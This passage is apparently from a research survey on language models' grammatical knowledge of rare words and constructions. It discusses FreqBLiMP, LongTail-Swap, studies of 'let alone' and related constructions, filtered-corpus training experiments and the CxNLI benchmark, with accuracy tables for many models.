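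The method comes from *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (Ide, Nishida and colleagues, 2024), which compared nine ways of scoring minimal pairs. On BLiMP, yes/no scoring gave the best result for five of the six models tested. It was also less sensitive to differences in token length between the two sentences, which is useful for rare words because they tend to split into more tokens. However, the base version of Llama 3 70B scored lower with this method (73.6 per cent) than with plain sentence probability (79.6 per cent).

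The choice of method changes the FreqBLiMP results considerably, as the accuracies below show.

| Model | Probability, common words | Probability, very rare words | Yes/no, common words | Yes/no, very rare words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 78.3 | 76.4 | 56.4 | 49.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.6 | 76.0 | 81.9 | 80.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.7 | 73.9 | 80.7 | 78.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.9 | 74.5 | 85.0 | 80.5 |
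| Mistral-7B | 78.5 | 77.7 | 74.9 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.1 | 77.5 | 82.9 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.3 | 75.7 | 86.6 | 84.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B, instruction-tuned | 59.1 | 58.3 | 89.0 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 75.3 | 77.1 | 87.2 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, instruction-tuned | 75.9 | 74.3 | 87.6 | 86.4 |

Gemma-4-E4B scores close to chance (50 per cent) on the yes/no questions, so its decline means little. The other six base models lose 1.6 to 4.5 points on these questions, which is more on average than they lose when scored by sentence probability. The effect of rare words is therefore still modest, but slightly larger than the probability scores suggest.

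The instruction-tuned Gemma-4-31B has the lowest average in the table when scored by sentence probability (58.9 per cent) and the highest when scored by yes/no question (88.3 per cent). White and Arase suggest that, after instruction tuning, the probability of a bare sentence may reflect the model's preference for a dialogue format more than it reflects grammar.

Format is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested agreement in 101 languages and placed each sentence inside the chat format that the instruction-tuned models expect. Gemma-4-31B's score still fell from 85.6 per cent before instruction tuning to 76.1 per cent after it. For example, the base model gave "Many details remain to be worked out" a higher probability than "Many details remains to be worked out", while the tuned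 model did the reverse. When asked directly which sentence in each pair was correct, the tuned model scored 82.3 per cent, so it had kept more of its grammatical knowledge than its sentence probabilities suggested.

In the same study, however, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B did worse when asked, scoring 57.3 per cent compared with 79.2 per cent by probability. Size may be part of the reason. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models and found that those with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better by probability, while larger ones did better when prompted. The two methods also tended to disagree about which pairs a model got right, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

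*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) found prompted judgements inferior to probabilities, and warned that a poor result from prompting is not conclusive. The results for the instruction-tuned Gemma show that a poor result from probabilities isn't conclusive either. Studies of instruction-tuned models should report both scores, because a low score on one method is weak evidence of missing knowledge if the other score is high.

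### Contrasts that depend on knowing the word

The average loss is small because gains in some paradigms offset large losses in others. The table gives averages for six base models, leaving out Gemma-4-E4B.

| Contrast | Yes/no, common words | Yes/no, very rare words | Change by yes/no | Change by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive with two possible antecedents | 90.5 | 72.6 | −17.9 | −9.9 |
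| Passive with a *by* phrase | 91.4 | 76.2 | −15.1 | −14.1 |
| Verb without its object | 87.0 | 72.6 | −14.4 | −1.6 |
| Passive without a *by* phrase | 93.5 | 80.0 | −13.5 | −9.6 |
| Verb meaning "cause to happen" | 93.1 | 83.9 | −9.2 | −0.1 |
| Gender of a reflexive | 97.9 | 89.4 | −8.5 | −7.5 |
| Verb agreement across a relative clause | 82.3 | 87.3 | +5.0 | +9.1 |

In the contrasts with large losses, the right answer depends on a fact about a particular word. One reflexive pair in the very rare set is "Every songster imagines a bhikkhuni edifies herself" and "A bhikkhuni imagines every songster edifies herself". The first is acceptable because *herself* has to refer to the nearer subject, but only someone who knows that a bhikkhuni is a Buddhist nun can tell. Similarly, "Shysters thieve" is complete but "Shysters chasten" is not, because *chasten* needs an object, a fact that can't be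 inferred from its spelling.

Agreement requires much less knowledge of the word. In "A yokel that nationalizes the maskers chafes", the reader only has to notice that *yokel* is singular and that *chafes* has the matching ending, so someone who had never seen either word could still reject *chafe*.

Rare words can even make agreement easier, because common words sometimes form a misleading phrase. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", the verb must agree with *lieutenant*, but "sergeants have" is a familiar sequence that favours the wrong form. In the very rare version, "This gamine who had homogenized most zombis has whopped some galangals", the misleading sequence would be "zombis have", which will have appeared rarely in most models' training data. When models were scored by sentence probability, a relative clause between subject and verb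 lowered accuracy by 24.3 points with common words and 17.1 with very rare ones. The gain in accuracy with rare words is therefore more likely due to the absence of misleading familiar phrases than to models having learned agreement better for those words.

The scoring method also matters for individual contrasts, and a flat score or a steep fall under one method is hard to interpret without the other. Measured by sentence probability, accuracy on verbs without their objects hardly changes, but it starts at only 66.6 per cent, so it had less room to fall. Measured by yes/no questions, it starts about 20 points higher and declines substantially. Gemma-4-31B shows the opposite pattern on one type of ellipsis, where accuracy falls from 60.9 to 37.5 per cent by probability but stays at about 92 per cent by yes/no question.

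### Unfamiliar words, odd sentences and other explanations

A model might do worse on the very rare pairs simply because the pairs are flawed. To check this, White and Arase had three native English speakers judge 720 pairs, 15 from each of 12 paradigms in the original BLiMP and in each of the three new sets. They chose eight paradigms on which the models had declined, three on which the models had been stable, and one as an exploratory case. The judges could pick a sentence or say that they could not decide, and they rated from 1 to 5 how natural the acceptable sentence sounded. All three judges passed all 12 attention checks.

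| Paradigms and word set | Correct when judges decided (%) | Could not decide (%) | Naturalness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining, common | 97.7 | 15.6 | 3.28 |
| Declining, rare | 91.5 | 21.4 | 2.67 |
| Declining, very rare | 87.7 | 32.5 | 2.27 |
| Stable, common | 98.4 | 7.4 | 2.15 |
| Stable, rare | 97.6 | 7.4 | 2.02 |
| Stable, very rare | 98.4 | 5.2 | 2.00 |

The judges struggled with the same paradigms as the models. In the declining group, about 59 per cent of their responses to the very rare pairs were decided and correct, compared with about 82 per cent for the common pairs. Unknown words were a major reason. The judges blamed them for 53.8 per cent of their undecided responses in the very rare set and 1.8 per cent in the common set. Odd meanings are a less likely cause, because the sentences in the stable paradigms sounded even less natural and the judges were still right about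 98 per cent of the time.

At least two of the three judges chose the intended sentence in 593 of the 720 pairs. A majority could not decide on 91 pairs, the judges split three ways on 25, and a majority chose the wrong sentence in 11. White and Arase reviewed those 11 and found no reason to reverse any answer.

They then rescored the models on only the pairs that at least two judges had got right. Across nine models, the loss in the declining paradigms shrank from 6.7 points to 4.2, so unclear or overly obscure pairs explain only part of the decline. The 4.2 figure is a rough estimate, because each set started with only 15 pairs per paradigm and the filter removed more pairs from some sets than from others.

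In the declining paradigms, the three human judges' accuracy on the pairs they answered fell by 10 points, while the models' accuracy fell by 6.7. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the judges could skip pairs and the models could not. But skipping probably spared the judges some wrong guesses, so rare words are unlikely to have reduced the models' accuracy more than these judges'.

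Rare words also bring unfamiliar word combinations. To separate the two effects, White and Arase compared pairs within the same paradigm and word set by how often their word combinations occur in the Corpus of Contemporary American English. By sentence probability, the base models scored 75.8 per cent on the quarter of pairs with the least familiar combinations and 78.0 per cent on the quarter with the most familiar. That 2.2-point difference is far smaller than the losses on passives and reflexives. However, it is an average over all 67 paradigms, and most combinations in the very rare set do not occur in the corpus, which leaves little variation to compare. Unfamiliar combinations are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the losses, but they could still play a larger role in particular paradigms.

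Token length does not explain the decline either. Sentences in the common and very rare sets have about eight words, but the very rare ones average 14.0 tokens, compared with 9.7 for the common ones. When White and Arase matched pairs by token length, the average decline, measured by sentence probability, rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points. The matching discarded about two thirds of the pairs, so the exact size of the increase may not mean much.

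### LongTail-Swap

FreqBLiMP cannot show how often a word like *bhikkhuni* appeared in a model's training data. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) solved this problem by testing models trained on a known and very small corpus. The models come from the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on 10 million or 100 million words, amounts closer to what a person hears and reads. Algayres and colleagues counted every noun and verb in the training text and grouped them by number of occurrences, such as once, two or three times, four to seven times, and up to 512 or more. In the larger corpus, *garrulity* and *sternum* occur once, while *cup* and *television* occur at least 512 times. They excluded words with much more common inflected forms, since a model could learn about the rare form from the common one.

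Algayres and colleagues sorted the original BLiMP pairs by the same counts from the 100-million-word corpus. Only 285 pairs fell into the group for words that occur once, compared with 44,760 in the group for words that occur 512 or more times.

They used Llama 3.1 405B to write new sentences, then swapped the target words between two sentences to create two incorrect ones. The benchmark has three tasks:

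- **WordSwap** tests meaning. "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea" become "The boat is sleeping on the mat" and "The cat is sailing on the sea".
- **InflectionSwap** tests whether the model knows which form of a word fits. "He couldn't sleep last night" becomes "He couldn't sleeping last night".
- **AgreementSwap** tests specific rules, such as agreement between subject and verb. "The strategist analyzes" becomes "The strategists analyzes".

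Using four sentences prevents a model from scoring well just because it assigns one word a higher probability. A model that always gave *cat* a higher probability than *boat* would get the sentence about the mat right and the sentence about the sea wrong.

A WordSwap question would be unfair if the training text gave no clue to the word's meaning. To check for this, Algayres and colleagues took a training sentence containing the rare word, replaced the word with the invented word *blick*, and asked Llama which of two new sentences used *blick* correctly. They kept a set of four sentences only if Llama passed this test for both words, with the choices in both orders. Each remaining question can therefore be answered from a single example, at least by a model with 405 billion parameters. No human judges took part in this filtering, so the benchmark lacks the kind of check that revealed problems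 in FreqBLiMP.

The researchers tested eight model designs with roughly 125 to 150 million parameters, each trained once on 10 million words and once on 100 million. Some, like GPT, predict the next token; others, like BERT, fill in hidden tokens; and a few combine the two. The table shows how many points their accuracy fell, on average, from the most frequent words to the least frequent.

| Task | Trained on 10 million words | Trained on 100 million words |
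|---|---|---|
| WordSwap | 31.9 | 29.1 |
| InflectionSwap | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| AgreementSwap | 12.6 | 7.9 |

Rare words reduce accuracy most on the test of meaning, WordSwap, and least on the test of agreement, AgreementSwap. The real contrast is larger than the difference in scores, because the two grammatical tasks include word forms that never occur in the training text, while the rarest words in WordSwap occur once. In the models trained on 100 million words, accuracy on AgreementSwap was only weakly related to word frequency.

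The models also differed more on rare words. On WordSwap, the gap between the best and worst models trained on 100 million words was 3.8 times as wide for the rarest words as for the most frequent.

Even for words that occur once, the models usually stayed above the chance level of 50 per cent. They might have guessed the meaning from familiar word pieces or learned it from the single occurrence. Algayres and colleagues also trained models that treated every word as one indivisible token, so these models could not guess from pieces. A model trained this way on 10 million words still scored above chance on words it had met once, which suggests that one occurrence can be enough. A model trained on 100 million words scored at chance. The researchers suspect that a model of fixed size forgets such words when it is trained on more text.

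Models that read text one character at a time did better than the others on the two grammatical tasks and generally worse on WordSwap. These models always process endings such as *-s* and *-ed* separately from the rest of the word, so they can apply a grammatical rule to a word that was rare in their training data.

Finally, Algayres and colleagues added a sentence from the training text containing the target word before each test sentence, and left the added sentence out of the probability calculation. On WordSwap, this raised accuracy by about five points for words with fewer than eight occurrences, and 15 of the 16 models improved. It typically lowered accuracy on both grammatical tasks, and on WordSwap for more frequent words. An example can evidently give these models some of a rare word's missing meaning, but it doesn't help them with the word's grammar.

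### Relative and absolute rarity

In the two benchmarks, *rare* refers to very different amounts of exposure during training. Llama 3 70B, the predecessor of one of the FreqBLiMP models, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to Hu and colleagues. If that is about 10 trillion words, with frequencies similar to those in Speer's list, a word with a Zipf frequency of 1.85, the median of the very rare set, would occur about 700,000 times. In the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus, it would occur about seven times.

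This difference probably helps explain why the losses in LongTail-Swap are so much larger, although its models are also far smaller and its tasks are different. It also means that FreqBLiMP provides little evidence about words that appear only a few times in a large model's training data. LongTail-Swap does test words this rare, but its models are so small that the results may not apply to large ones.

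FreqBLiMP covers 67 grammatical contrasts, so it can show which ones models handle poorly with rare words, such as passives. LongTail-Swap tests only three kinds of agreement and has no passives or missing objects, but it can relate accuracy directly to how often a word appeared in a model's training data, including words that never appeared. Both benchmarks still find that agreement holds up well with rare words and that knowledge specific to a word does not, which makes the pattern more credible than either study could alone.

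Neither benchmark has been able to test large models on words whose frequency in the training data is known. White and Arase propose counting their test words in pretraining corpora that are open to researchers. The counts could show whether models misjudge a verb like *loll* because it appeared too rarely in their training data, or still misjudge it after hundreds of thousands of examples.

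## Learning a rare construction: "let alone" and its relatives

"He doesn't like shrimp, let alone squid" means that he likes neither, and that squid is the harder of the two for him to like. With *or* in place of *let alone*, the sentence still rules out both foods but no longer ranks them, so the ranking is part of what the *let alone* construction means. In the standard analysis, which Charles Fillmore, Paul Kay and Mary Catherine O'Connor published in 1988, the two phrases are points on a scale, with the second higher than the first. The scale depends on the situation. "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" ranks rocks by how hard they are to lift, while "They couldn't see a bright light, let alone a dim one" ranks lights by how hard they are to see.

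The grammar of *let alone* is unusual too. Like *and*, it can join two nouns or two verb phrases, but it has restrictions that *and* lacks:

- It cannot join two full clauses, as in "I couldn't lift the box let alone I couldn't lift the crate".
- It cannot appear in the highlighted part of a sentence beginning with *It is*, as in "It is the box let alone the crate that I couldn't lift".
- It usually needs a negative word, or a near-negative such as *barely*, so "I could lift the box let alone the crate" sounds wrong.

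A model could learn these restrictions just from where *let alone* appears in text, without knowing whether the box or the crate is harder to lift, so form and meaning need separate tests.

### Removing a construction from the training text

A model that scores well on *let alone* may have learned it from examples of the construction itself (direct evidence) or worked out the grammar from related patterns in other sentences (indirect evidence). Filtered-corpus training can distinguish between these. Researchers delete every sentence they can find that contains the construction, train a new model from scratch on the remaining text, and test it on the construction. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports that filtering had little effect on models' judgements of grammar.

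Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, applied the method to phrases like "a beautiful five days", where *a* unexpectedly comes before a plural noun. They trained small models on the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus, in which they found 2,448 examples. A model passed a test item if it scored the correct phrase higher than all four corrupted versions, one with the adjective and number swapped and three with a word missing. Guessing would pass 6.25 per cent of items (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70 per cent, and models trained without the 2,448 examples still passed 47 per cent.

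The search may have missed a few examples, so Misra and Mahowald tested how much difference stray examples could make. Adding 300 phrases with a scrambled word order to the training text barely affected the models' scores on either the scrambled phrases or the real ones. To look for the source of the indirect evidence, they deleted phrases that treat a plural amount as a single unit, such as "a few days" or "six months is a long time". This made the models rate the construction as less probable, while deleting a larger amount of unrelated text had less effect. The experiment tested only form, so it doesn't show whether the models understood these phrases.

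### Form without meaning in small models

Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Let Alone*, used the same corpus and the same kind of model to test both form and meaning. *Let alone* occurs fewer than 300 times in the corpus. Each test of form compares *let alone* with *and*. For example, removing the negative from "Max couldn't lift the red box let alone the blue box" makes the sentence ungrammatical, but the version with *and* stays grammatical. A model gets the item right if removing the negative lowers its score more for the *let alone* sentence than for the *and* sentence, and if the same happens when the colours are swapped. Because both orders must be right, chance is 25 per cent.

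The meaning test adds a second sentence. After "I couldn't afford the red sunglasses let alone the black sunglasses", the black pair should be more expensive. The models trained on the full corpus scored between 88.1 and 98.6 per cent on the three restrictions but 4.9 per cent on meaning. GPT-4.1 scored 94 per cent on the same meaning items when prompted, so the items are answerable.

A model that merely associated black with high prices would get one order right and the other wrong, and so would fail the item. A score of 4.9 per cent therefore does not mean that the models had learned the scale backwards. The models also scored the right and wrong follow-ups almost equally, which suggests that *let alone* hardly influenced them. The gap extends beyond *let alone*, since Oba and Sugawara also found that models trained on child-sized amounts of text made few correct judgements about the meanings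 of nine constructions.

Scivetti and colleagues then filtered the corpus in several ways and retrained the models. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Sentences removed | Needs a negative | Cannot join clauses | Cannot follow *It is* | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 88.1 | 96.5 | 4.9 |
| *Let alone*, *much less*, *never mind*, *not to mention* (2,312 sentences) | 91.9 | 97.6 | 93.7 | 9.3 |
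| The same, plus *more than* and *less than* (about 70,000) | 84.9 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 11.2 |
| Every sentence with *let* or *alone* (about 180,000) | 62.9 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 6.4 |

The models did almost as well on form when trained without any examples of *let alone* or its relatives, so they must have learned most of the restrictions from other sentences. Removing the words *let* and *alone* altogether had a much larger effect. Scivetti and colleagues conclude that the models used what they had learned about the two words elsewhere. That is plausible, but a model trained without a word has learned nothing about how to process it and might fail any test containing it.

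The models in the last row scored 62.9 per cent even though they had never seen either word of the construction, so the test of negatives has a weakness. The researchers suspect that *and* is slightly unnatural after a negative, where English often uses *or*. If so, a model could pass many items just by having learned how *and* is used.

The high scores on joining clauses may also overstate what the filtered models had learned. As a control, the researchers used a shortened pattern that *let alone* does allow, as in "I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone you the red crate". A model that accepts this pattern should score about 25 per cent on the control. Training on the full corpus gave a score of 37.5 per cent, and training without *let alone* and its relatives gave 58.1 per cent. The filtered models apparently tended to reject anything resembling a clause after *let alone*, even when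 the grammar allows it.

### When indirect evidence is not enough

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for training sentences that help models learn a construction without containing it. For 15 grammatical patterns from BLiMP, they used influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence contributed to a model's preference for the grammatical sentence in a pair. They then removed the 60,000 most influential sentences other than direct examples, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus, and retrained the models. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. One influential sentence, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", apparently helped the models with harder sentences, in which a relative clause separates *themselves* from the noun it refers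 to.

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, trained models on 10 to 50 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of five. They removed direct examples of four patterns that linguists have long considered hard to learn from the speech children hear. Transformers, the standard design for language models, still scored above chance on all four, and restoring the direct examples had no consistent effect. However, some scores were only just above chance. With 10 million words, the models chose the right reflexive pronoun 52.8 per cent of the time, against 50 for guessing.

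Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, got a different result with up to 5.6 billion tokens. In their two largest corpora, removing the direct examples lowered accuracy to about chance or below for three of the four patterns. The effect was clearest for words such as *anymore*, which need a negative, as *let alone* usually does. With the largest corpus, accuracy on these words fell from 86 to 54 per cent. The drop on a rule about word order in questions is less informative, because even the model trained on the full corpus scored only 58.7 per cent.

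Sindlinger and colleagues chose patterns because they seemed likely to depend on specific examples, and they trained only one model for each condition. Some of the patterns also depend on a small set of words, so filtering may have removed much of what the models could learn about those words, as it did with *let* and *alone*. Their results therefore don't contradict the *let alone* study, but they do show that a model's success with one construction without direct examples doesn't reliably predict how it would do with another.

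### A new test with natural scales

In May 2026, Scivetti and colleagues, a partly different team, criticised the 2025 test of meaning. "I couldn't lift the orange crate, let alone the green crate" implies that the green crate is heavier, but nothing about the colours suggests a difference in weight. A model might know what *let alone* means and still fail to work out what scale the sentence is about. The 2025 researchers chose colours deliberately to avoid testing knowledge of the world, which small models have little of.

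The new test covers four constructions and uses adjectives with a natural order, such as *tiny* and *huge*. The table shows how often each phrase occurs per billion tokens in the training text of Olmo 3 and Pythia, two model families with openly available training data. Not every match is a true instance of the construction, so the last column gives the share of true instances among 100 occurrences of each phrase in the Corpus of Contemporary American English.

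| Phrase | Olmo 3 text | Pythia text | True instances in sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Let alone* | 4,261 | 2,874 | 100% |
| *Much less* | 8,671 | 5,521 | 44% |
| *Not to mention* | 3,862 | 2,183 | 38% |
| *Never mind* | 807 | 796 | 31% |

*Much less* is the most frequent phrase, but many of its occurrences are ordinary comparisons such as "This one costs much less". If the shares in the sample also hold for the Olmo 3 text, *let alone* is the most frequent of the four constructions, and the *never mind* construction occurs only about 250 times per billion tokens. *Let alone* is not very rare compared with single words. Its frequency in the Olmo 3 text is about 3.6 on the Zipf scale, slightly below that of *café*.

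### Measuring the effect of the construction

Each item has a first sentence and two possible follow-ups:

- **First sentence:** "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one."
- **Follow-up that fits:** "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one."
- **Follow-up that does not fit:** "Lifting a tiny rock is harder than lifting a huge one."

A model could prefer the first follow-up just because it is true of rocks. To control for this, the researchers replaced *let alone* with *or*, which rules out both rocks without ranking them, and measured the preference again. They calculated it from surprisal, the negative logarithm of a probability, which is higher for less probable text:

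D = surprisal of the "harder" follow-up − surprisal of the "easier" follow-up

The model gets the item right if D is larger after *let alone* than after *or*. Accuracy is the share of items it gets right, and chance is 50 per cent.

Suppose that, after *let alone*, a model assigns a surprisal of 22.5 to the "harder" follow-up and 20.0 to the "easier" one. D is then 2.5, so if surprisal uses natural logarithms, the model gives the "easier" sentence about 12 times the probability of the "harder" one. If the surprisals after *or* are 22.1 and 20.4, D is 1.7 and the ratio is about 5.5. The model gets the item right because *let alone* strengthened its preference. If D were 2.8 after *or*, the model would get the item wrong, even though it preferred the true sentence both times.

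This method counts even a slight strengthening as a success, so high accuracy does not mean that *let alone* has a large effect on a model. A model could also succeed if *let alone* merely triggered an association between huge rocks and heaviness. The researchers therefore also used reversed sentences such as "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one". This sentence is odd, but it implies that the tiny rock is harder to lift, so *let alone* should now make the "harder" follow-up more probable than *or* does. A model that relied on its knowledge of rocks would tend to get this wrong.

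### Results by model size and training data

The researchers tested 36 models ranging from 68 million to 13 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy across the four constructions for some of these models. The tests of form are similar to those from 2025, but here chance accuracy is 50 per cent.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Form (%) | Meaning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 125 million | 180 billion | 98.4 | 50.9 |
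| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 260 billion | 98.0 | 36.2 |
| Ettin encoder | 400 million | 2 trillion | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| Ettin encoder | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 91.9 | 71.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 260 billion | 96.7 | 56.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 260 billion | 96.4 | 86.7 |
| Pythia-12B | 12 billion | 260 billion | 96.3 | 96.5 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 7 billion | 4 trillion | 96.0 | 60.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 94.6 | 80.1 |

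Even the smallest models did well on form. On meaning, most models with fewer than about 400 million parameters scored near or below chance. Larger models generally did better, but there were many exceptions. For example, the Ettin encoder with 400 million parameters beat the one-billion-parameter version by more than 20 points. The items come from only 198 templates, so a model's responses to a few of them can move its score well away from 50 per cent. A score of about 60 per cent is therefore weak evidence that a model understands the constructions.

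When Scivetti and colleagues analysed model size, amount of training data and model type together, only size had a statistically significant effect. This is weak evidence that the amount of data is unimportant, because models from the same family usually have the same training data. The amount therefore varies mainly between families, which also differ in design.

The number of training examples cannot fully explain the scores. Multiplying the frequency of *let alone* by the size of the training text suggests that Pythia-12B was trained on about 750,000 instances of the phrase and Olmo 3 7B on about 26 million. Yet Pythia-12B scored 98.9 per cent on *let alone* and Olmo 3 only 79.9 per cent.

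The new results only partly answer the criticism of the 2025 test. They show that some models of moderate size can interpret these constructions, at least when the scale is natural, but not that the colours made the 2025 models fail. The new paper states that models trained on human-sized amounts of text also fail its tests of meaning, but the 36 models it lists were all trained on at least 3 billion tokens. The most useful comparison is with OPT-125M, which has nearly the same design as the 2025 models and was trained on over a thousand times as much text. It still scored at chance on the natural scales, so the colours were probably not the only problem in 2025.

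### Form before meaning

To find out when models learn the construction's form and meaning, the researchers tested 19 training checkpoints of Pythia-12B. Accuracy on form peaked early. Accuracy on meaning rose above chance only after the model's BLiMP scores had levelled off, then improved gradually, as did its scores on EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge. Gains on meaning tended to coincide with gains on EWoK's questions about physical relations (a correlation of 0.48). Knowing more about objects may help a model learn what *let alone* means, but a correlation cannot establish that.

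Pythia-12B also learned to handle the reversed sentences at about the same time as the ordinary ones, though it ended up somewhat less accurate on them. It had evidently learned something about the constructions beyond facts about the world. Early in training, the accuracy of two smaller Ettin models jumped on the ordinary sentences but not on the reversed ones, so they probably relied more on what they knew about the world.

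The tests of meaning are harder than the tests of form, which could explain part of the delay. A model can pass the tests of form by learning which words occur near *let alone*, but the tests of meaning require it to connect two sentences and a scale. The order in which models pass the tests therefore doesn't prove that they learn form and meaning separately.

### Whether more data would help

Some grammatical patterns remain difficult even for models trained on huge amounts of text. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, give the example of "It's herself that Maria blamed", where a reflexive comes before the noun it refers to. On the BLiMP pairs for this pattern, a small GPT-2 model scored 37.2 per cent after training on 100 million tokens of web text and 36.2 per cent after 10 billion. Llama 3 70B, trained on more than 15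 trillion tokens, scored 49.6 per cent, no better than guessing.

Renduchintala and Bhatia tested whether the models simply lacked examples of the nine BLiMP paradigms on which the small model scored below 50 per cent. For each paradigm, they replaced 1 per cent of the 100 million training tokens with text from the language model GPT-OSS 120B, which they had instructed to use the pattern in stories, news reports and other genres. This added about 3,000 examples of the pattern. As a control, they trained a model on the same amount of generated text without a target pattern.

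| Pattern | Web text only | With untargeted text | With targeted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ever* in a sentence with *only* | 20.9 | 17.0 | 69.4 |
| *All* or *every* with *there is* | 23.4 | 12.6 | 51.8 |
| *That* or a question word before a distant gap | 23.8 | 24.6 | 41.2 |
| *Ever* in a question | 30.8 | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| Reflexive before its noun | 37.2 | 44.7 | 78.9 |
| Question about part of a subject | 40.4 | 31.3 | 52.2 |
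| *Which* or *whose* separated from its noun | 45.3 | 44.6 | 63.2 |
| Question about one half of an *and* sentence | 46.5 | 40.7 | 62.4 |
| Reflexive after a relative clause | 49.0 | 50.4 | 46.0 |

Accuracy rose on eight of the nine patterns, although two stayed below 50 per cent and two more were barely above it. The strongest result was for the reflexive before its noun, where about 30 examples raised accuracy to 72.3 per cent. No other version of the training text raised it above 50.8 per cent. After that training, the small model did far better on this pattern than Llama 3 70B.

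The other gains are less clearly due to the added examples. Text aimed at two unrelated patterns raised the score for *ever* with *only* to about 45 per cent, a gain roughly half as large as the one from the targeted text. For questions about part of a subject, text aimed at *ever* in questions raised the score to 49.5 per cent, close to the 52.2 per cent from the targeted text. GPT-OSS also wrote its examples from templates for the BLiMP patterns, so the models may have learned those sentence types without learning a more general rule.

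Renduchintala and Bhatia conclude that scarce data is the main obstacle to learning eight of the nine patterns. They did not count how often the patterns occur in ordinary web text, so their evidence for scarcity is indirect. The experiment does show that a small model can learn several of these patterns from a few thousand examples or fewer, and that adding more ordinary text does not reliably supply those examples.

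These tests all measured form, which small models already handle well for *let alone*. Researchers could run a similar experiment on meaning by adding a few thousand *let alone* sentences to the 100-million-word corpus, with enough context to make the scale clear, and then repeating the test with the rocks. If the models still failed, their size or limited knowledge of the world would be a more likely explanation than a shortage of examples.

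## A familiar sentence pattern with a less common meaning: CxNLI

"He hammered the metal flat" and "I bought the apples fresh" both consist of a subject, a verb, an object and an adjective, in that order. In the first sentence, the hammering makes the metal flat. In the second, the apples were already fresh when I bought them. Linguists call the first construction the resultative and the second the depictive. Neither has a fixed phrase like *let alone* to identify it, so a reader has to tell them apart using knowledge of the world, such as the fact that hammering can flatten metal.

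A template can turn both sentences into questions for natural language inference, in which a model judges whether a second sentence follows from the first. The template here is "The [verb]-ing caused the [object] to become [adjective]":

- **Resultative:** "The hammering caused the metal to become flat" follows from the first sentence.
- **Depictive:** "The buying caused the apples to become fresh" contradicts the second.

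A model that gave every sentence of this form the resultative meaning would get the first question right and the second wrong.

### Entrenchment and the two sets of questions

In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), Wesley Scivetti and colleagues used this contrast to test an idea about entrenchment, which is how firmly repeated use has tied a form to a meaning. The resultative often occurs with *make*, as in "I made my hair smooth". On their account, this frequent version anchors the meaning, and speakers can then extend it to "I brushed my hair smooth". The depictive goes with almost any verb, so it has no such anchor. The researchers expected models to handle unusual words in an entrenched construction but to struggle when the same form carried a less entrenched meaning.

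The first set, CxNLI, has 435 items covering eight common constructions. Most of the sentences come from a collection of real examples, such as "The jackhammer pounded us deaf" and "I yawned my way back to the Narrow Neck". The second set, CxNLI-Distinction, has 99 items covering the five constructions that share their form with another construction.

| Common construction | Example | Same form, different meaning |
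|---|---|---|
| Resultative | "I brushed my hair smooth" | "A famous emperor buried scholars alive" |
| Action aimed at something | "Marco grabbed at the ladder railing" | "Other units exploded at this complex" |
| Caused motion | "I threw the stone across the river" | "I introduced her to my boss" |
| Motion | "Armed troops marched to the substations" | "They're listening to the same podcast" |
| Filling or supplying | "Samsung flooded the market with advertising" | "I use a mouse with my left hand" |

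Some items in the second set test the wrong meaning, such as whether burial made the scholars alive. Others test the right one, such as whether they were alive beforehand, so a model cannot do well by rejecting everything.

### Scores on the two sets

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with no worked examples in the prompt and with three from CxNLI.

| Model | CxNLI, no examples | CxNLI, three examples | Distinction, no examples | Distinction, three examples |
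|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60 | 79 | 26 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 96 | 58 | 57 |
| o1-preview | 90 | 90 | 46 | 45 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59 | 73 | 38 | 35 |
| Llama 3 70B | 74 | 91 | 52 | 50 |
| Human annotators | 90 | – | 83 | – |

On the common constructions, the best models matched the annotators even though the words were unusual. Bonial, Pellegrin and colleagues report a similar result in *From Form to Function*, where the best combination of model and prompt scored 94 per cent on a larger set of 1,500 items from the same collection of sentences.

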